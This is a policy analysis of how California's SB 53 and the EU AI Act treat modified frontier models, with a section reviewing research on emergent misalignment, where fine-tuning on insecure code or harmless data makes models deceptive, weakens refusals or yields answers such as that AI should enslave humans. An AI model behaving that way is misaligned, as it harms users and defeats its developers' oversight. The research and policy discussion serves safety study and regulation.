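Later training counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it can bring a model under SB 53 for the first time. For example, a developer might release a model just below the threshold in March, without a report, and then in September release a version that further reinforcement learning has taken above it.

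The September version is the developer's first frontier model in this line, so the developer should treat it as new and publish a report. The developer doesn't need to decide whether the reinforcement learning "substantially" changed the March version, because the March version wasn't a frontier model.

The developer may have had other duties before September. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a model for which it "intends to use" enough compute. If the developer planned the reinforcement learning from the start, it was already a frontier developer in March.

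### Changing someone else's frontier model

A company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model usually doesn't have to publish a transparency report. SB 53 counts the person training a model as a frontier developer only if that person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold of more than 10^26 operations. A bank that uses 4 × 10^20 operations to adapt a model falls far below that threshold, even though the resulting model took more than 10^26 operations in total.

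On this reading, a company that modifies another's model has to spend more than 10^26 operations itself. The EU's one-third rule can be stricter or looser, depending on the original:

| Compute used to train the original | EU threshold for the modifier | Likely SB 53 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 6 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

The original developer may not have to report on the modified version either. If it published the model's weights, another firm could download them, remove the model's refusals and deploy the result. The original developer hasn't deployed the altered version, and the firm that did isn't a frontier developer, so SB 53 requires no report from anyone. Yet removing refusals may change the risk more than anything the original developer did after release.

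Fine-tuning through an API is different because the developer usually keeps the weights and runs the modified model for its customer. Under a literal reading of SB 53, the developer is making a modified version of a frontier model available to a third party, and would have to publish a report if the customer's changes were substantial. Requiring a separate public report for each of several thousand customers' models would be absurd, and a court would probably look for a way to avoid that result. The developer could reduce the problem by assessing in its main report what customers can do to the model with the fine-tuning service.

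### Smaller frontier developers

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has to report on a substantially modified model but doesn't need a framework, so it never has to publish a test for substantial modification. Its report would also be brief, and for most updates it could copy the previous report and change the release date.

Few companies were in this position when the law passed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. But training runs are growing, and a well-funded start-up can train a very large model before it has much revenue. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need more legislation.

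Whether a frontier developer counts as large depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year. If a start-up's revenue first passes $500 million in 2026, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027 and needs a framework that explains how it decides when a model is substantially modified.

### What the developers have written

Some of the largest developers have not written the test that the statute calls for. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which addresses both laws, equates the EU's Model Report with California's transparency report. But its criteria for updating that report apply only to models subject to the EU AI Act, and it has no express test for when a model is "substantially modified" under SB 53.

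OpenAI may apply the same criteria in California, since most of its models are probably available in both places. The criteria would fit poorly there, because they depend on whether OpenAI still has a basis for accepting the model's risks. A model could become far better at programming, which many people would call a substantial modification, and still need no updated report under these criteria because its risk stayed within what OpenAI accepts.

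xAI, which makes the Grok models, has gone backwards on this point. Its first framework under the law, xAI (2025), dated 30 December, included a statement that it complied with the California act. It had no test for modified models, but xAI did undertake to share benchmark results with "relevant audiences" when it made major new releases. The framework's replacement, xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June and doesn't mention the California act. It lists the release of an updated model among the events that may lead to a small-scale evaluation, in wording very close to OpenAI's, and promises only that xAI will document the results of its risk assessments.

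The first xAI framework also had numerical limits. Before deployment, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie in fewer than half of cases on MASK, an honesty test. These limits could have formed part of a test for modified models, since an update that raised the answer rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 25 would at least show that the model had moved closer to the limit. The June version has only a general commitment to acceptable risk.

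Anthropic said in a December 2025 post that its Frontier Compliance Framework covers SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI developers revise such documents, reproduces the compliance framework's changelog. Anthropic issued four versions between 19 December 2025 and 24 July 2026. The listed changes concern risk tiers, thresholds and terminology, not how Anthropic decides that a model is substantially modified. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the framework, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

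According to Zhu, version 2.2 of Anthropic's voluntary policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model's performance in risky areas had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Version 3.0 replaced this rule in 2026 with risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic announced the new schedule but didn't mention that it had dropped the fourfold trigger.

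Google DeepMind's framework includes tests of how dangerous a model is. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the latest version adds "Tracked Capability Levels", which prompt assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical. Levels like these can't be the only test of whether a model has been substantially modified, because a model can change a great deal without moving from one level to the next.

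The table gives the closest wording these companies have published. The quotations for Anthropic, Meta and the Korean company Naver are from Zhu's study.

| Developer and document | Wording | What the wording governs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Basis for accepting risk "has been materially undermined" | Updates to the Model Report for models under the EU Act |
| xAI, December 2025 | "upon new major releases" | Sharing benchmark results |
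| xAI, June 2026 | "the release of an updated model" | A possible small-scale evaluation |
| Anthropic's voluntary policy, version 2.2 | "4x or more in Effective Compute" | A comprehensive risk assessment (trigger since dropped) |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | "Tracked Capability Levels" | Assessment and safeguards as risk grows |
| Meta, 2026 | "Deploy with mitigations" | Release of a model at the high-risk level |
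| Naver, 2024 | Performance has "increased six times" | An evaluation before the usual quarterly one (since dropped) |

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe how the company determines that a model is substantially modified. None of these passages does so directly, which looks like a gap in compliance for OpenAI and xAI. Neither version of xAI's framework contains such a description, and OpenAI's contains one only if the reader assumes that the EU criteria also apply in California.

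A hypothetical update shows how much the lack of a test for substantial modification matters. Three months after a full assessment, a developer releases a version with 1.5 times the effective compute. Its success rate on cyberattack tests has risen from 30% to 40%, and the developer still considers the risk acceptable. Anthropic's former trigger would not have required a new assessment. OpenAI could conclude that its basis for accepting the risk still holds. xAI might run a small evaluation and not publish the results. Under any of these three approaches, the developer could leave the old report in place, with its old cyberattack score.

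### What developers published in 2026

Most of the named releases on record came with full documents. OpenAI published a system card with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February. *Claude Sonnet 5 System Card*, a page on the tracking site ConductAtlas, describes a card for that Anthropic model that includes evaluations of cyberweapons and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

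SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its risk summaries by the time it deploys a model. Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). AllMind's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, a summary of Meta's own announcement, describes a Safety & Preparedness Report that Meta "will issue" for the model. If Muse Spark is a frontier model and the report came out after the release, Meta needed to publish the required information in another document by 8 April.

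Updates that produced only an addendum, or nothing, are much harder to count, because SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the public or the state when it decides a change isn't substantial, or to explain why. An outsider who notices that a chatbot behaves differently can't tell whether the company judged the change too small or never assessed it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53, which involved GPT-5.3-Codex, concerned a large developer's duty to comply with its own published framework. Nobody in the dispute argued about whether the model was a substantially modified version of an earlier one.

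OpenAI released the model in early February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework called for special safeguards to prevent such models from engaging in behaviour such as deception, sabotaging safety research and hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

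OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the group had misread it. In the system card, OpenAI had explained that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

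Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected that defence. He wrote, after reading the documents, that the criteria didn't "look ambiguous", and suggested that OpenAI should have either followed its plan or changed it before the release. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the new model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

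The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no enforcement action appears to have become public since.

OpenAI's weakest point is the timing. A company that finds its safety rule ambiguous can amend it, and if the change to its framework is material, SB 53 requires the company to publish a justification within 30 days. If the system card's explanation changed what the framework required, OpenAI arguably owed that justification. If the explanation only restated the original meaning, OpenAI has to show that a reader could have found that meaning in the original text.

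A similar accusation might be harder to bring now. OpenAI designates its May 2026 framework as the one for SB 53, and keeps the Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic divides its two documents similarly. A promise about when to reassess an updated model is easiest to enforce if the company puts it in the compliance document.

### The case for letting developers decide

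A fixed definition would soon go out of date. If California had required a new report after every fourfold increase in effective compute, it would now be enforcing a threshold that Anthropic has abandoned. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it preserved "flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". Its December post proposed a federal law under which developers would update system cards "if models are substantially modified", but also did not define the term. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, used "substantially revised" for much the same duty.

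Developers also know their models better than a legislature does. One company may find that a small amount of reinforcement learning greatly changes its model's ability to attack computer systems, while another may see larger effects from new tools. Each can write a test for the changes that matter most in its products.

The promises have legal force once a large developer publishes them. SB 53 requires the developer to write, implement and comply with its framework, and a breach can lead to a fine of up to $1 million. In August 2025, xAI published a safety policy and soon afterwards released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that violated it, according to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. SB 53 was not yet law, but the same conduct in 2026 could violate it.

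A strict definition might also have lost SB 53 the support it needed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state legislation through June 2026, finds that the most demanding AI bills failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law.

### The case against

The main problem is that SB 53 gives developers an incentive to be vague, because it penalises them for breaching their frameworks but sets no standard for how precise those frameworks must be. If a developer promises a new report whenever a cyberattack score rises by five points, anyone with the scores can prove a breach. Promising a new report after "significant" changes is much less risky. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that it is "legally unclear" what counts as a violation.

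Different tests for substantial modification also make the reports hard to compare. If one company publishes a new card for every small release and another publishes one a year, the second may look more stable only because it uses a higher threshold.

Even a precise test is of limited use if nobody checks whether the company applied it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and describes what the law provides as "disclosure of intent". This objection is especially strong for model updates because the evidence that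 a change was substantial is usually in test results that only the developer has.

A developer can also change its test. Anthropic argued in December 2025 that SB 53 would stop companies from abandoning safety commitments "quietly", but Zhu's study gives reason to doubt this. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. For eight of those pairs, the developer had published some account of what it changed. For 252 of the 392 material changes in those pairs (64%), a reader could not learn from the account what had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if naming the general kind of commitment affected counts as enough.

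Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers left 70% of weakened commitments unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Language models did much of the coding and no one else independently checked Zhu's decisions, so the exact percentages could shift. But the difference in direction held in seven of the eight pairs.

SB 53 doesn't seem to have led developers to identify more of their changes yet. They failed to identify 60% of the changes in the three pairs completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards, though eight pairs are too few to say much about the law's effect. In one of the later revisions, Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve, and SB 53 requires a review only once a year. Microsoft's changelog described the change as "Adjusting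 the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

A developer could weaken its test for modified models in the same way. It might replace "any update that raises a cyberattack score by five points" with "major updates" and justify the change as a clarification of its criteria. Because of the 30-day period, a company that relaxed the test on 1 May and deployed an update without a report on 2 May could try to rely on a rule that the public might not see until the end of the month. But a court might well hold the company to the version that was on its website when it deployed the update.

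### Proposals for a firmer rule

The flexible approach can be improved without a single definition for every company. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, so that readers can check the list against the text. A *redline*, a copy with every edit marked, would meet that requirement. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most revisions of its voluntary policy, but not for the largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0.

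ARI's August 2026 blueprint for federal law goes further, proposing minimum standards for published safety frameworks and independent assurance that developers meet them (ARI, 2026). Such a standard could require every framework to list the kinds of change that always call for a new report, and let the developer add others.

The Carnegie Endowment's report on putting SB 53 into practice, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 10 November 2026), treats published risk information as half of the law's design. Companies choose their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then need the means to verify what the companies claim. The report lists how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be among the choices California must make early, and it calls for a stronger system for evaluating models. Several contributors have since moved to organizations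 with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cal OES.

For transparency reports, that approach would mean checking decisions not to publish as well as the reports themselves. A reviewer with access to a developer's test results could sample updates released without a report and check whether the developer's own criteria, honestly applied, would have required one.

The choice also matters outside California. New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text as SB 53, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, and SB 53 has inspired a similar framework in Illinois, according to the Carnegie report. California's Department of Technology could raise the issue with the Legislature in its report on possible updates to the law, for which it took public comments until 1 June 2026, according to its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. But a California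 State Assembly committee analysis describes the department's task as recommending changes to the law's scope, which concerns the companies and models the law covers rather than the updates they must report.

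## Does training compute show how much a model's behaviour has changed?

The European Commission's one-third rule uses training compute to indicate whether a modification has significantly changed a model, but compute is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed. Researchers have changed models' behaviour across many subjects with roughly a millionth of the compute that the rule requires. The same amount of training on different data had almost no effect.

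### Insecure code and unrelated harm

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every example answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time in tests. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Some claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others offered violent or illegal advice.

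On eight selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful in ways its developer never intended, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%. The researchers, who call this effect *emergent misalignment*, first released the finding in February 2025, and *Nature* published the journal version in January 2026.

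As controls, the researchers trained other copies of the model in a very similar way, some on secure code and some on the same insecure code with a user openly asking for it, for example for teaching. Neither group showed similar misalignment. The amount of training was about the same, so the content and context of the examples, rather than compute, made the difference.

The fine-tuning took very little compute. Suppose each of the 6,000 examples has 500 tokens and the model sees each once, for 3 million tokens in total. If the original training used 10 trillion tokens, the fine-tuning used about 0.00003% as many, and roughly that share of the original compute. The one-third threshold is about a million times higher.

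Other teams have since produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

The fine-tuning data can even look harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate number sequences, then deleted any that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666. Fine-tuning another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

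### How reliable is the effect?

Not every model reacts this way. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models, training each twice with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models that found misalignment rates well under 1%.

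In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models with the same training settings on 13 datasets chosen to cause misalignment. They scored the change in each model from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, whose misalignment rate rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that their fine-tuning method may have affected too little of that model's unusual architecture. The two newest models changed least, so results from GPT-4o, released in 2024, may overstate the risk for current models.

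Minor features of the data matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in the length of the training answers accounted for much of an apparent cure, in which a handful of well-behaved examples seemed at first to fix a misaligned model almost at once.

Within a single run, more training tended to bring more misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps and showed no significant misalignment, but its misalignment then rose sharply. In five of the seven runs that showed misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Betley and colleagues are less hopeful about early stopping, because the model they tracked kept improving at the task after misalignment had appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein used only 5,400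 examples in each run, so the difference in compute between a safe stopping point and a bad one is far too small for a compute threshold to detect.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using ordinary public datasets. In 84 of them, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

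A regulator who knew only the compute could not have told most of these versions apart, because they had the same number of training examples, 1,600. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After training on general or coding instructions, it complied with between 34% and 59%. After training on the same number of maths problems or medical exam questions, it complied with between 0.3% and 1.4%.

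A regulator also could not safely assume that maths data is harmless. The same maths problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in another model, OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that this maths dataset substantially reduced safety in two models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Its results presumably differ from those of Cao and colleagues because of the training settings or the safety tests.

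Much of the damage also came early. In the runs that Cao and colleagues checked partway through, 9 points of the eventual 22-point rise came in the first eighth of training.

These results don't mean that every such fine-tune should make a company the provider of a new model. The Commission's test concerns generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and a small model that answers more harmful requests may pose no systemic risk. Betley and colleagues also caution that their tests may not predict harm in practice. But a developer can't cite low compute as evidence that its model's behaviour stayed the same.

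### Changes that use no training compute

A new system prompt or tool can change a model's behaviour widely without using any training compute. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers left the model's weights unchanged and put bad advice into the prompt as demonstrations of how to answer. Human reviewers judged 31% of the model's answers misaligned when the demonstrations concerned finance, and 26% when they concerned sports. When the researchers presented the sports advice as a document instead, the figure was about 1%.

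Tools and prompts can raise capability as well. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) summarises a 2023 study by Tom Davidson and others of ways to improve a model after its main training. These included teaching it to use a search engine, prompting it to reason step by step, and having it produce several answers and pick the best. For each technique, Davidson's team calculated how much more training compute would have achieved the same benchmark score. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

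Those estimates are out of date. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into the models they sell, so a company that modifies one of these models today may gain less.

Newer experiments give mixed results. In the DeepSeek run, the model learned nearly all of a narrow skill from about 1,000 examples. General ability barely rose in tests by Domingues and colleagues, who measured knowledge, maths and instruction-following before and after fine-tuning. No model gained more than 1.3 points on average, and two lost about 6 and 7 points. The datasets weren't designed to make models more capable, so the result doesn't rule out gains from little compute, but it does mean that a model's behaviour can change a great deal while its general ability stays about the same.

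### The case for compute

A company can calculate training compute before it starts a modification, which gives compute an advantage over any test of the finished model. Williams and colleagues point out that nobody can assess a gain in capability until after the modification. A firm that crosses a capability threshold therefore learns about its new duties only after it has spent the money.

A compute figure is also hard to dispute, because two engineers with the same training records should arrive at similar totals. Measurements of behaviour are much less stable. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored the same model answers with different AI judges and cut-offs, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%.

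The strongest argument for a compute threshold may be the number of companies it spares from a model provider's duties. By early 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. If everyone who fine-tuned a model took on a provider's duties, most of the new providers would be small firms with little ability to test for serious risks, and regulators would have no time to read what they submitted.

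Williams and colleagues also note that any compute threshold is somewhat arbitrary, that a company can stop training just below it, and that changes that remove safeguards with little compute will fall below it. Yew and colleagues cite research that calls compute thresholds a gameable proxy.

A compute threshold can also apply to a company whose model has barely changed. Training had almost no effect on the behaviour that researchers measured in the secure-code controls, the maths and medical versions of Llama, and the Qwen3.8-27B runs. But these runs used little compute, so they don't show what happens near the one-third threshold. A company could plausibly reach that threshold by training a model on much more text of the kind it had already learned from, and end up with nearly the same model. Few companies would pay for that, and those that did could probably afford the cost of complying.

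So training compute is a reasonable way to decide which companies should have heavy duties, but companies and regulators can't use it to judge whether a particular update needs attention.

### Four other triggers

A law or a developer's policy could instead require a new assessment after a measured change in capability, after a measured change in behaviour or safeguards, after any change on a fixed list, or on a set date.

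| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured change in capability | New dangerous skills, including those that come from tools or prompts | Weaker refusals or more deception at the same level of skill | Tests after each change, with duties unknown until the results arrive |
| Measured change in behaviour or safeguards | Weaker refusals and emergent misalignment | Any behaviour that the tests don't cover | Large, repeated tests, and arguments over small changes |
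| List of change types | Every listed change, before release | New techniques, and unexpected effects of changes that look routine | Little testing, but many needless reports if the list is broad |
| Fixed review date | Gradual change, and changes that nobody flagged | Problems that begin and do harm between reviews | A review even when little has changed |

Williams and colleagues think a capability trigger is likely to be a good proxy for some risks. They are more doubtful about a list of techniques, because "fine-tuning" covers both trivial and drastic adjustments, and the list would need revising whenever engineers invent another technique. A list based on data is also hard to write, because information about biological weapons is difficult to separate from ordinary biology. The experiment with number sequences raises a more serious problem for such a list, because the harmful influence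 survived a filter designed to remove suspicious data.

Williams and colleagues sketch a combination of criteria that would apply only when the original model is already regulated. A company that modified such a model would take on duties if it had intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards, or if it had some other reason to believe that the risk could now be unacceptable. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on dangerous tasks, or heavy use of compute. They suggest setting the compute level very high at first, for example at 10% of the threshold for regulating an original model, which would be 10^24 FLOP if that threshold were 10^25.

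This rule is better than one based on compute alone, but the word "knowingly" leaves a gap. A company that fine-tunes on harmless data may have no reason to suspect that it has weakened the model's refusals, and it won't know unless it tests them. The rule would also need to require at least a short safety test.

### One fine-tune under each trigger

*A hypothetical example.* A software firm fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 4,000 customer-service conversations of 500 tokens each, or 2 million tokens in total. That takes about 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP. If the original training took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the one-third threshold is more than two million times what the firm used. The firm then tests the model:

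| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Customer questions answered correctly | 70% | 85% |
| Cyberattack tasks completed | 20% | 21% |
| Harmful requests complied with, out of 300 | 6 (2%) | 42 (14%) |

Suppose that a rise of five points in dangerous capability or in harmful compliance calls for a new assessment.

The capability trigger doesn't apply because the cyberattack score rose by only one point. If the firm had defined capability too broadly, the 15-point gain in customer service would have set it off needlessly.

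The behaviour trigger applies. Harmful compliance rose by 12 points, with a 95% margin of error of about four points, so the true rise is almost certainly more than five.

If a rule lists the types of change that trigger new duties, whether this change counts depends on the wording. "Any fine-tuning" would cover it along with thousands of harmless changes, while "deliberate removal of safeguards" would exclude it because the firm only wanted better customer service.

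The firm would eventually find the problem in a scheduled review. But if it releases the model on 1 February and the next review is on 1 July, customers will use the weakened version for five months.

In this case, only the behaviour test catches the problem before release and for the right reason. It is also the most expensive to do well, so it makes sense to use a broad list to decide which changes get a short test, and to do the full assessment only for changes that fail that test. A review date is still useful for catching slow drift that these steps miss.

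### Why small changes are hard to establish

The 12-point rise was easy to detect, but a smaller one might not be. If the number of harmful requests the model complied with had risen from 6 to 12 out of 300, the rate would have doubled from 2% to 4%, but the firm couldn't have ruled out chance because the margin of error on the difference is nearly three points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of that size, the firm would need to test each version on more than 1,100 requests. Gupta and colleagues found that many studies of emergent misalignment used about 50 questions, and some used fewer than 10.

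The choice of test questions can matter more than their number. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Betley's team got 20% misaligned answers on eight questions picked for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that using a different benchmark or judge could change the conclusion about how fine-tuning had affected a model's safety.

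Random differences between training runs add more variation. When Cao and colleagues repeated a fine-tune with three seeds, the rates of harmful compliance differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. For 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds but not others crossed the 10-point line. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) also reports surprising variation after seemingly trivial changes to the set-up. This variation is another reason to test every retrained version before release.

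Even a real rise in misaligned answers may have a harmless cause. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on odd but harmless material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and judged 4.5% to 5.9% of its coherent answers misaligned. A model that has become less competent can also give bad answers without any change in its tendencies. Domingues and colleagues therefore compared most of their fine-tunes with a control trained on the same prompts with well-behaved answers, and flagged cases where general ability had dropped by more than five points.

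Despite the noise, a developer can learn more by comparing two versions under identical conditions than by checking whether one version is below some absolute rate. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied five cut-offs to the same scores from 75 training runs. The misalignment rate depended on the cut-off, but at every setting more than 96% of runs showed a change in the same direction.

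Ferrario and Hatherley propose sorting measurements into broad levels, so that small fluctuations within a level don't trigger repeated alerts. If the top level starts at 90% accuracy, for instance, a fall from 95% to 93% needs no escalation, but a fall to 89% does. But a model that scores close to 90% could still fall below that threshold by chance from one test to the next, so the rule should also require the fall to exceed the margin of error.

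A single score can miss a change in behaviour entirely. Domingues and colleagues tracked eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on the study's scale in at least one behaviour. The largest difference was most often in deception. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged zero on Betley's questions, although their discrimination score had risen by 0.18.

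Under the EU's Code of Practice, a material change in a model's propensities can call for an updated Model Report. A developer that reports only one overall score could in good faith find no change even though the model has become more deceptive. Choosing the behaviours, questions, judge and cut-off before training prevents the developer from picking the most flattering combination afterwards.

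## When must harmful behaviour be reported as an incident?

A developer's duty to report an incident depends on what its AI has done, not on how much the developer changed it. If a hiring tool begins to reject qualified women when employers use it for a new kind of job, its provider may have to report that, even if nobody has updated the tool for a year. A vendor can also replace the entire model behind a product and have no incident to report, because the new version harms nobody.

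The size of an update does matter for older high-risk systems still exempt from the EU Act, because their providers don't have to report incidents under it until a significant design change ends the exemption.

### The harms that count in the EU

Under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, a *serious incident* is a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that causes one of these harms, whether directly or indirectly:

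- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition contains no thresholds, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes some for high-risk systems. The draft appeared in September 2025, after the Act's August deadline for the guidance. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission appears not to have published one by early December, so the thresholds could still change.

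The proposed threshold for serious harm to health is fairly low. Serious harm includes a condition that puts someone in hospital or keeps them there longer (possibly by just one night), a temporary impairment of a bodily function, and a psychological illness that prevents a person from doing significant daily activities.

The reporting threshold is much higher for critical infrastructure because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The draft's signs of irreversibility include the need to rebuild physical infrastructure, contamination of water or soil, and the loss of essential records that nobody can reconstruct. If a faulty update stops a water company's pumps for six hours before engineers restart them, the provider probably does not have to report the outage under this heading, however many homes lost their supply.

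The draft narrows the fundamental-rights category more than any other. Article 3(49) doesn't require the infringement to be serious, so read literally, it would make a provider report even one unlawful rejection by a hiring tool. The European Commission would limit reports to infringements that significantly interfere with rights under the EU Charter "on a large scale", because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, and a credit system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The limit is practical, but a court could reject it because the phrase "on a large scale" is not in the Act.

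Damage to property must leave the item unfit for its intended use, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. If an AI system crashes a €40,000 warehouse robot, a scratch wouldn't count, but a €3,000 fault that stops the robot from lifting anything would.

### Proving that the system caused the harm

The European Commission proposes a familiar legal test of causation, under which an incident or malfunction caused the harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it.

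A *malfunction* includes any failure to deliver the performance that the provider declared in its technical documentation. The hypothetical hiring tool described earlier had a declared minimum accuracy of 85% for candidates aged 50 and over, but scored 81% after retraining. If the vendor released that version, the shortfall would be a malfunction under the draft, but it would become a serious incident only if it led to one of the listed harms, such as age discrimination on a large scale. A provider that declares detailed minimums to protect future updates therefore also makes it easier for others to show that its system malfunctioned.

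The harm can be indirect, so a provider can't avoid reporting just because a person made the final decision. In one of the draft's examples, a system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the result, and the wrong treatment injures the patient. In another, a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender, and the employer considers only those who passed the automated check.

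The draft covers only harm from a system used for its intended purpose or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way, and excludes incidents due to users' unexpected errors. Whether that exclusion applies when doctors trust a system too much could be disputed. If the instructions tell doctors to check every dose but the screen shows 200 recommendations a day with an "accept all" button, a provider would struggle to argue that unchecked acceptance was unexpected.

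### When a high-risk provider must report

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must always report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was responsible, and within 10 days.

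The limit falls to two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and for a *widespread infringement*. One example of the latter is when a company harms people's collective interests through the same unlawful practice in at least three EU countries at the same time. The European Commission says the infringement must also be a serious incident.

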